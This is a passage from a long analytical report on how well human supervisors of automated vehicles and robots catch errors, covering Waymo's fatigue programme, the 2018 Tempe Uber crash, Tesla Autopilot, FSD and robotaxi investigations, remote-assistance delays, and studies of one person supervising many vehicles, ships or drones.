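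For a company that tests robotaxis around the clock, this suggests that the hour of the shift and the driver's sleep beforehand matter more than whether software is steering. A rule that limits only shift length would not account for most of the difference between a rested driver at noon and a tired one at 3 a.m. Drivers can also stop watching without being sleepy, and the well-rested daytime drivers may have been wide awake but thinking about something else.

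Waymo has published more than most companies about how it manages fatigue in its test drivers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme, and *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) sets out a fuller version. Trent Victor, who led the Volvo test-track experiments before he joined Waymo, co-wrote the 2022 paper. Waymo has urged other developers to adopt a similar programme, according to Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk* (2022).

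CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) lists five parts of Waymo's fatigue programme. Drivers receive continuing education about fatigue and learn to recognise and report it. Waymo also assesses their vigilance while they drive, gives them extra activities to keep them engaged, and adapts their schedules.

Most of these measures have some support from research. The extra activities resemble the occasional questions that helped Mishler and Chen's participants, and schedules can address the effect of night driving that the Swedish researchers measured. Self-reporting looks weaker, because Greenlee's 2019 experiment suggests that people can't easily tell when monitoring has become too hard. A driver who loses pay by stopping early also has a reason not to report a problem. Assessing vigilance during the drive helps guard against both problems.

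To judge how well the procedures work, one would need to know how many of the software's errors test drivers catch in the first and last hours of their shifts, both before and after the programme began. No independent researcher appears to have published such figures for Waymo or any other developer.

The shortage exists despite extensive driving. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's cars had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads by then, mostly with a trained driver at the wheel. Even 10 million of those miles, at an average of 25 mph, would amount to 400,000 hours, or 50,000 eight-hour shifts, whereas the closed-track experiment sketched earlier needed 160 shifts. Regulators could ask companies for anonymised results by hour of shift as a condition of a permit, which would not require a new study.

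### Google's commuters

Waymo's distrust of human supervision dates from its years as Google's self-driving car project. In 2012, Google lent cars with a prototype system for motorway driving to employees from outside the project for their commutes. The employees promised to pay attention throughout and knew that cameras in the car were filming them. The company later said they came to trust the system quickly. At 65 mph, one turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat. Others put on make-up or used their phones, and at least one fell asleep.

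Google stopped developing the system and decided to build a car that would not need its occupants to take over. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* gives the same reasoning, citing the research on inattention and the company's early testing.

The story has been influential, but it is weak evidence about how often supervision fails. Google released anecdotes but no rates, so we don't know whether most of the commuters behaved this way or only a few. Waymo also sells a service that competes with driver assistance, and it benefits from the belief that supervision doesn't work. Still, the commuters were in real traffic, had promised to pay attention and knew they were on camera, so ordinary owners seem unlikely to be more careful.

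The company gave up on having customers supervise the software but kept using human supervision for testing. The two decisions are reasonably consistent because test drivers have training, a shift schedule and an employer who checks on them. They also need to supervise only until the software is good enough to drive alone, while a car owner would have to supervise for as long as they kept the car.

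### What California's disengagement counts could measure

California's annual list of disengagements was for years the closest thing to public data on test drivers. Newspapers often used it to rank companies by miles driven between disengagements, and people sometimes treated that figure as a sign that test drivers were doing their job.

The figure can't support either use. Suppose that over a certain distance, the software makes *E* dangerous errors, the test drivers catch a share *C* of them, and they also take over *P* times as a precaution when nothing was wrong. Leaving aside the times when the system switched itself off, the number of disengagements is

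D = E × C + P.

A company reported only *D*. Any number of combinations of the other three give the same result, as these invented fleets show.

| Fleet | Dangerous errors | Share caught | Precautionary takeovers | Disengagements | Errors nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 40% | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 20 | 40% | 2 | 10 | 12 |

All three fleets report 10 disengagements, although fleet C leaves twelve times as many errors uncaught as fleet A. If a company's drivers become less attentive and nothing else changes, its disengagements fall and it appears to have improved. A company could also lower its count by discouraging drivers from taking over early, although regulators should want early takeovers.

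The California DMV replaced the counts with reports of system failures in 2026, largely because of *P*. Companies had also argued for the change, partly because they found reporting every routine deactivation burdensome. A takeover now counts only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably.

This removes most of *P* from the figure, which makes it a better guide to how well the equipment works, but it doesn't help with *C*. If all the errors in the table count as system failures, fleet A now reports nine, fleet B four and fleet C eight. Fleet A looks the worst because its drivers are the most alert.

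Some software errors may not count as malfunctions. A car whose software was never trained to recognise a ladder could miss one even though everything in it was working as designed. A company might reasonably say that a driver who steered around the ladder was not responding to a malfunction. Such takeovers are the best evidence of a test driver's vigilance, because the car gives no sign that anything is wrong. It would help if the department stated whether it expects companies to report them.

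To measure *C*, someone has to count the errors without relying on the driver. One way is to review the car's recordings afterwards. If reviewers find 40 dangerous errors and the driver took over in 30 of them, the driver caught about 75 per cent. The estimate will be too high if the reviewers and the driver tend to miss the same errors, but the company could still use it to compare the first hour of a shift with the seventh.

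*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them with a test driver. Waymo's researchers simulated what would have happened if the test drivers who switched off the automation had left it on. There were 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted another 29.

Test drivers prevented 29 contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about one every 210,000 miles. At 25 mph, a driver working full time would prevent one roughly every four years. None of the 47 actual or simulated contacts was likely to cause severe injury. Despite long stretches with nothing to do, the drivers seem to have prevented more contacts than occurred.

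The test drivers' success rate can't be taken as 29 out of 47, or 62 per cent, because some of the other 18 events were cases in which another vehicle ran into the test car and no amount of attention would have helped. The simulations also depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Still, with this method a company can estimate what its test drivers contribute from records it already keeps. If Waymo added how long each driver had been on shift, it could begin to see whether the misses came late in the shift, although it would need many more miles of driving to be sure.

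## Crash investigations where a supervisor was present

Companies rarely publish how often their test drivers miss something, but after a death, investigators can examine the car's recordings and the driver's phone records. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes to find their causes. It can't write regulations or fine anyone, and it doesn't decide who is legally at fault. NHTSA looks for defects across a manufacturer's fleet and can press for a recall.

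### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

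| Seconds before impact | Software | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
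| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

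The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as an object that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The car didn't alert the driver during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely, and by then it was too late to prevent it.

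Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Uber relied on the driver instead. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that Uber had removed a very useful backup.

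A driver who was watching the road could probably have stopped in time. In a police reconstruction, an officer driving the car at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away, although he knew whom to look for. The car was about 107 metres from Herzberg when its radar detected her. Stopping from 45 mph would have taken about 53 metres, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and the braking rate that police calculated for that road. Vasquez would therefore have had to notice Herzberg no later than about 2.6 seconds before impact.

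### Where the driver was looking

A camera in the car recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which test drivers logged events, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

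The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes that evening, the last 19 in autonomous mode, so a limit on shift length would not have prevented the crash. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which included motorised dummies in the road, and had since completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The vigilance decrement is also a poor explanation. The video shows Vasquez repeatedly looking at something in the console before the car left for the public road, so her inattention didn't develop during the drive. Complacency that built up over months is a better explanation. She had worked for Uber since June 2017, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

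### The empty passenger seat

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It said a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and it wanted to put more cars on the road.

The NTSB concluded that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a second person who could watch the road. The extra work doesn't explain this crash, because Vasquez hadn't needed to touch the tablet for 19 minutes. The second person's absence probably mattered more, because a colleague might have seen Herzberg and would have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch television.

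Uber could still have checked on its drivers through the cameras. Managers said they made random spot-checks, but the company couldn't document how often and admitted that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks turned up 18 test drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

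After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a break after two. The camera addresses what happened in Tempe much more directly than the time limit does.

### What the driver did and what the job made likely

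Vasquez broke a rule she knew about. Many people do monotonous jobs without watching television. Looking away from the road for five seconds at 45 mph is dangerous in any car. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

Uber had nonetheless created a job in which drivers were likely to stop watching the road. They repeated an 11-mile loop alone, often at night, in a car that usually handled it, and the company almost never checked whether they were watching. Uber should have recognized the problem from the 18 drivers it had caught not watching.

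The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which it thought might have resulted from drug use. The board recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing driver inattention before they test. California's 2026 rules still don't specifically require such a plan.

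Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. They charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). Charging only Vasquez fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

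It is reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for using her phone, but punishing her did nothing to keep the next driver on the same loop attentive. A second person in the car or a working system of checks might have helped with that.

### A Tesla owner in Mountain View

Five days after the Tempe crash, Walter Huang was driving to work in Mountain View, California, with his Tesla's Autopilot switched on. The car steered into the paved triangle between the motorway and an exit lane, then accelerated and hit a barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h). Huang didn't brake or steer away, and he died in hospital.

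The NTSB found in its 2020 report that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. The driver, Huang, didn't respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. Its last warning to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier.

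Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. He therefore had unusually good reason to watch the road there, which suggests that telling owners about a system's weaknesses may not be enough to keep them attentive.

The NTSB also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement, which relied on force applied to the steering wheel. In 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the board had asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect inattention. All but Tesla had replied by the time of the 2020 report.

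### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA began a wider investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 reported crashes before closing the case in April 2024. It set aside about half, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there wasn't enough information.

In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. Investigators had enough detail in 109 crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19. These drivers seem either not to have been looking, like Vasquez, or to have been waiting for the car to act, like some of the Volvo test-track drivers.

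NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's name and behaviour led drivers to expect too much of it, and that its checks on their attention were too weak. But NHTSA selected crashes to study, so its data would leave out drivers who noticed a stopped fire engine and braked in time, and its findings don't measure what share of Autopilot users were inattentive.

Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 was supposed to address these weaknesses. A software update made the visual warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, or used it away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could temporarily lose access to Autosteer. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

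When NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and part of the remedy was opt-in and easy to reverse. That inquiry was still open in late 2025. Counting crashes after the update can't show whether the remedy worked, because even a good remedy wouldn't prevent them all. NHTSA would need to compare similar driving before and after the update, and check whether drivers watched the road more or, as in the IIHS study of reminders, mostly learned how to stop the reminders.

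### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which depends entirely on cameras. Sun glare, fog and dust can impair the cameras, so the system is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system may have failed to do so. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either gave no warning or gave one immediately before impact.

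Tesla told investigators that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more crashes, because limits in Tesla's data prevented it from identifying them consistently.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, which means it has enough evidence to suspect a significant defect, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and such analyses are often the last step before a recall (Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*).

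NHTSA is treating a missing warning as a possible defect. In July 2026 it wrote to Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or even that they were responsible for intervening (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). Tesla can argue that the owner of a Level 2 car must watch the road whether or not a warning comes. NHTSA's approach seems better, because a driver can see fog or a low sun but has no direct way to tell whether the cameras can still detect the car in front.

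A separate inquiry opened in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that it covers 2.9 million vehicles and that the agency was looking at 62 complaints by December. Regulators say many drivers in crashes reported that the car had behaved erratically without warning. At a junction, a supervisor has very little time to tell whether the car is about to stop. In January 2026 the agency gave Tesla until 23 February to answer its questions.

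Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes from federal records in November. Companies can redact much of what they report, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn what the driver was doing. Knowing that an automated feature was on isn't enough to tell whether it caused the crash or whether an attentive driver could have prevented it.

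### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, two of which caused minor injuries (CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*). Tesla first reported one of the injury crashes, which happened in July 2025, as causing only property damage. It changed the report in December to show that someone had gone to hospital, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*.

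In one crash, a bus and a stationary robotaxi collided, so the monitor may have had no way to prevent it. In two others, a car reversed into a pole or tree, which someone watching the area behind the car might have prevented. Where the monitor sits also affects whether they can intervene. According to Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, the monitors sit in the front passenger seat, where they can't easily steer or reach the brake pedal. Other accounts put them behind the wheel in some crashes.

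Tesla redacted its descriptions of its robotaxi crashes for months. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that fuller versions, which appeared in 2026, showed that remote drivers had been in control during at least two of the crashes. In both, a monitor was behind the wheel. In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and a remote driver took over, sped up and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

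The monitors may have assumed that the remote driver could see the obstacle, or they may have had too little time to take back control. Either way, the remote driver's actions led to the crash, and adding a second human supervisor didn't prevent it. By November 2026, a critical blogger had counted five cases in the crash data in which remote operators had intervened (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*).

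Later crashes are weaker evidence about monitors, because Tesla began running some cars without them in January 2026. That September it put the Cybercab into service in Austin, a car without a steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Cybercabs were involved in eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Comparing their crash rate with that of monitored cars may not show what monitors contribute, because the vehicles, software and routes may all differ.

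### Why these crashes don't give a reliable rate

Several news reports have calculated a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. The news site Electrek estimated that the robotaxis had covered about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. With 14 crashes, that works out to about one every 57,000 miles. Dagens compares this with Tesla's figure of one every 229,000 miles for ordinary drivers, and with one every 98,000 miles for Waymo.

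The mileage is an estimate, and Tesla hasn't shown how much of it the robotaxis drove with a monitor aboard. If the true figure were 1.2 million miles, the crash rate would fall by a third. Even if 800,000 is right, 14 crashes are so few that chance could have noticeably affected the rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, a range that includes the Waymo figure.

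The larger difference from ordinary drivers is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could partly reflect what counts as a crash. Drivers often don't report scraping a pole, while robotaxi companies have to report much smaller incidents. In September 2026, for example, Tesla reported a car that had driven over a pothole in Dallas, after which a passenger said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). The difference could also partly reflect where the cars drive, because busy city streets produce more minor collisions per mile than motorways do.

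NHTSA's crash reporting rules depend on the level of automation. A company must report a crash involving an automated driving system if it causes more than $1,000 of property damage. For a Level 2 system, it must report only more serious crashes, such as those in which an airbag inflated or someone went to hospital. Robotaxi crashes in Austin therefore can't be compared directly with crashes in Tesla owners' cars or in Tesla's Level 2 ride service in California.

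The distance driven by owners is also uncertain. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The agency needed these figures to calculate a crash rate, but they would not be enough if the kind of driving changed. According to Motorhead, the share of FSD miles driven away from motorways rose from 36 to 42 per cent in about a year. That shift could raise crashes per mile even if the software and its supervisors were no worse.

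Crash data also miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition that accused Tesla's robotaxis of speeding through active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Nobody had reported a crash, but a monitor who lets a car speed through a school zone is failing to supervise it.

### The crashes that supervisors prevented

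Even a perfectly measured crash rate for monitored cars would not show how well monitors do their job. Suppose all 14 crashes came from software errors that a monitor could have caught. If monitors catch half of such errors, they prevented another 14 crashes. If they catch 90 per cent, they prevented 126. NHTSA's data would contain the same 14 reports in both cases, although the software would have made five times as many of these errors in the second.

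The same gap exists in the Tempe evidence. Uber's fleet had driven Vasquez's route about 50,000 times, for a total of roughly 560,000 miles. Test drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving. The software was poorly designed for these pedestrians, so drivers may have braked for many of them, but the NTSB report gives no count. One death on this route also does not yield a useful fatality rate, since investigators examined the route only because someone had died there.

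A single well-documented crash can prove that a particular failure is possible and show how to fix it. Uber changed its software to keep track of a pedestrian's earlier positions and to brake immediately in an emergency. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Investigators could also trace the failure to managers who had removed the second operator from the car and rarely reviewed recordings of the operators, which a crash count would not have shown.

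To learn how often drivers were watching the road, Uber would have needed to review a random sample of ordinary trips, and it already had the video. Watching 200 clips of ten minutes each would have taken about 33 hours. If one driver in 20 was using a phone at any given moment, about ten of those clips would probably have shown it.

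## Evidence on remote supervision and on one person watching several machines

A remote supervisor may be responsible for dozens of machines, while a test driver watches one car. The problems that arise depend largely on whether the supervisor has to watch the machines or respond to requests from them.

Someone who watches several machines can miss a hazard at one while looking at another. Suppose a person has five screens and looks at each for four seconds, so a full round takes 20 seconds. If a hazard is visible on one screen for three seconds, the person has a 35 per cent chance of looking at that screen at some point during that time (4 + 3 seconds out of every 20). With 20 screens, the chance is about 9 per cent. Alarms and peripheral vision improve these odds, but trying harder helps little while the person is looking at another screen.

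An operator who answers a machine's requests for help can ignore the machine until it sends one. The usual failures are that requests wait in a queue or the operator gives a wrong answer. However alert they are, the operator can't catch a mistake that the machine doesn't report.

Answering vehicles' requests and watching vehicles also require different backup staffing. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to control automated vehicles remotely at roadworks, cites a question from Hashimoto and colleagues: if one person looks after *N* vehicles and one of them needs that person's full attention, how many extra people are needed for the other *N* − 1? The others can wait in a safe place if they only send requests, but if they need watching, someone else has to take over watching them at once.

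### Fan-out

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can serve, which they called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time, *N*, is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time, *I*, is how long a person must spend on the robot before leaving it alone again. Fan-out is

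F = N/I + 1.

Suppose a vehicle can drive alone for 9.5 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it drives alone, the person has time to help 19 other vehicles for 30 seconds each. Adding the first vehicle gives a fan-out of 20.

The interaction time has to include working out what is going on as well as giving the instruction. In the Delft experiments, people needed about seven seconds to locate the cars around them. If the 30-second figure left this out, the interaction time would be 37 seconds and the fan-out about 16.

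Vehicles also lose time waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied operators of several drones and added up the time drones waited because the operator was busy with another drone or hadn't realised they needed attention. Including these waits cut the estimated number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67 per cent, and the operator's loss of situational awareness caused most of the delay. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, this loss alone cut the estimate by 36 per cent, which would reduce 20 vehicles to about 13.

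Neglect time is especially hard to measure for a car because the car can stop performing acceptably without requesting help, as when it drives past a stopped school bus. The time between requests can therefore overstate neglect time, and a car that never detected its own mistakes would have the highest measured fan-out.

### Why 300 vehicles need more than 15 people

When each vehicle needs 30 seconds of help in every ten minutes, 300 vehicles keep an average of 15 people busy (300 × 0.5/10), or one person per 20 vehicles. A team of 15 can keep up only if the requests arrive in perfect rotation and each takes exactly 30 seconds. In practice, several vehicles will need help at once, and a team with no slack can't catch up afterwards.

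The figures below are rough estimates of the delay, based on queueing theory. They treat the time between a vehicle's requests and the length of each interaction as random, with exponential distributions and the same averages as before.

| Staff on duty | Vehicles waiting, on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11 | 23 seconds |
| 16 | 5 | 11 seconds |
| 18 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| 20 | Fewer than 1 | 1 second |

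Adding three people almost eliminates the wait because, in a large shared pool, random peaks in one vehicle's requests tend to coincide with quiet periods in another's. A company can therefore respond quickly on an ordinary day with a small reserve of staff.

The calculation assumes that vehicles request help independently, which they don't in a blackout or a snowstorm. Suppose a common problem makes every vehicle request help after 4.5 minutes instead of 9.5. Handling the requests would then require 30 people. With 18 on duty, the queue grows until about 120 of the 300 vehicles are waiting, and the average wait rises from three seconds to 200. The queue stops growing there only because a waiting vehicle makes no further requests.

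### One ship or three

Some of the most direct evidence on watching several machines comes from ships. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024) asked trained navigators and people who played video games to supervise simulated vessels. Participants monitored one vessel or three for five or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical situation. Some had software to support their decisions.

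People performed worse when they monitored three vessels instead of one, had less time to act, or lacked the decision software. Neither navigators nor gamers outperformed the other group overall. Longer monitoring made people more bored but had only a minor effect on their performance.

The small effect of monitoring time seems to conflict with Mackworth's clock test. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because trouble on a ship develops over time, while the signals in the clock test were brief. The longest wait was only 30 minutes, so the study can't show what happens towards the end of a watch.

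Twenty seconds may be too short to take over even one vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which people could be expected to need more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. For conventional merchant ships, survey results suggest that responding and regaining an understanding of the situation can take minutes. A ship at 10 knots moves about 100 metres in 20 seconds, while a car at 100 km/h travels more than 550. Someone supervising several cars in the same way could not expect to take over in time.

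According to Christensen and colleagues, nobody has published a demonstration of one person reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. Most remote centres still assign one operator to each vessel. The group is developing a software product to fill this gap. After an alert, the software chooses a cautious manoeuvre, such as moving away from a burning boat, and continues it until a person takes over. They tested it on images of 40 harbour scenes and in a live run with one vessel. Software like this could make supervising several ships more practical by giving the supervisor more time, but only if it recognises the danger.

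Supervisors may also perform worse when they have too little to watch. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of how people work with groups of robots, reports that both very low and very high workloads harm performance. This may explain why people did best with about five vehicles in the study cited in California's debate over staffing ratios. Five is not a general limit, because the best number will depend on how much work each vehicle requires.

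### Commanding 100 robots

In military field trials, one person has supervised far more machines than this. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams et al., 2023) reports evidence from the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which a commander directed drones and ground robots at an urban training site. The researchers used several kinds of measurement to estimate the commander's workload. It frequently crossed the estimated threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

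Another OFFSET team tested whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes exercises at five urban training ranges over four years, in which the team deployed vehicles based on objectives for the whole mission. The commander of such a swarm can send a group of drones to a building without following each one, so the number of robots is a poor measure of how many things the person has to watch.

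These trials are encouraging for tasks in which the group can succeed even if some of its members fail. They are poor evidence for a fleet of robotaxis, because every car must be safe for pedestrians. Adams and colleagues also measured the workload of only one team's commander, so their result shows that such a mission is possible but doesn't establish that most people could do it.

Another DARPA competition shows how supervision can grow even when designers try to limit it. The competition allowed each team one human supervisor for robots exploring underground. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that designed its robots to need very little human help. But at the team's first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for objects they found. The team later let the supervisor choose destinations for the robots and drive them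 with a joystick. As the fleet grew larger and more complex, the supervisor's workload "increased substantially".

The supervisor in that competition caught errors that the robots had not flagged, which is a good reason to have a person check their reports. But every new way to intervene also gave the supervisor more to do. An estimate of fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, would have been much too high if it had been based on the original design.

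### Seeing through cameras

Remote operators have less information than people on board. *Introducing ROADS* cites earlier work on ships that identified the problems as delay, reduced situational awareness, and the loss of physical sensations and surrounding sounds. For example, someone driving a car remotely can't feel a wheel start to climb a kerb. That sensation would have been a useful warning when the Tesla robotaxi crashed into a fence.

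*Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* studied six participants as they monitored and controlled simulated unmanned cargo ships using a prototype built on a ship's bridge system. It concluded that people's perceptual limits could cause problems even if every technical component was reliable. Six people are too few to estimate how often such problems would occur.

Vibrations might replace some of the missing sensations. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 18 people at Cranfield University in England. Participants monitored a simulated car or drone using four camera views, a vibrating vest, or both. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles approached from roughly 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, arriving in a little over three seconds.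 These hazards could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

Participants rated their situational awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. The vest improved their ratings of awareness without increasing workload, even when the screens were off. But people's ratings of their own awareness tend to reflect their confidence more than what they know, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The vest's vibration pattern also showed where the hazard was, so the computer must already have located it. The vest could help a supervisor respond to a hazard the software had detected, but not find one it had missed.

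The study compared drones and cars, one at a time, so it doesn't show how well a person can watch both at once. It does suggest that a staffing ratio should count the two differently.

### Delay

Remote staff also see everything slightly late. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote assistance. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists the one-way delays they disclosed. Waymo's was about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. Nuro reported 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. May Mobility's normal delay was 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

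The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in that time. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort and limits it to 10 mph. At that speed, the car would travel 1.3 metres during the same delay. No comparable research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

Markey's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay in communicating with remote assistants in the Philippines. An extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters when an assistant takes several seconds to read a question, understand the scene and answer. A wrong answer is also more dangerous than a slightly late one.

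In one example from the senator's report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard may work well when the vehicle can detect the danger, as when an assistant suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist about to enter it. It works much less well when the car requests help because it can't determine something, such as whether it has to stop for a bus, since it then can't check the assistant's answer.

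### Long shifts at a desk

Researchers have studied fatigue much less in remote operators than in drivers. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings et al., 2013) reports one of the longer experiments. Participants oversaw several simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time, and their ability to sustain attention declined over the session.

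Distraction didn't always harm performance. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The person with the second-best score, only 1 per cent below the best, regularly switched between the task and other things. This supports letting people who answer alerts do something else while they wait. It would be a bad policy for someone who has to notice, without an alert, that a robot is rolling towards a wheelchair user.

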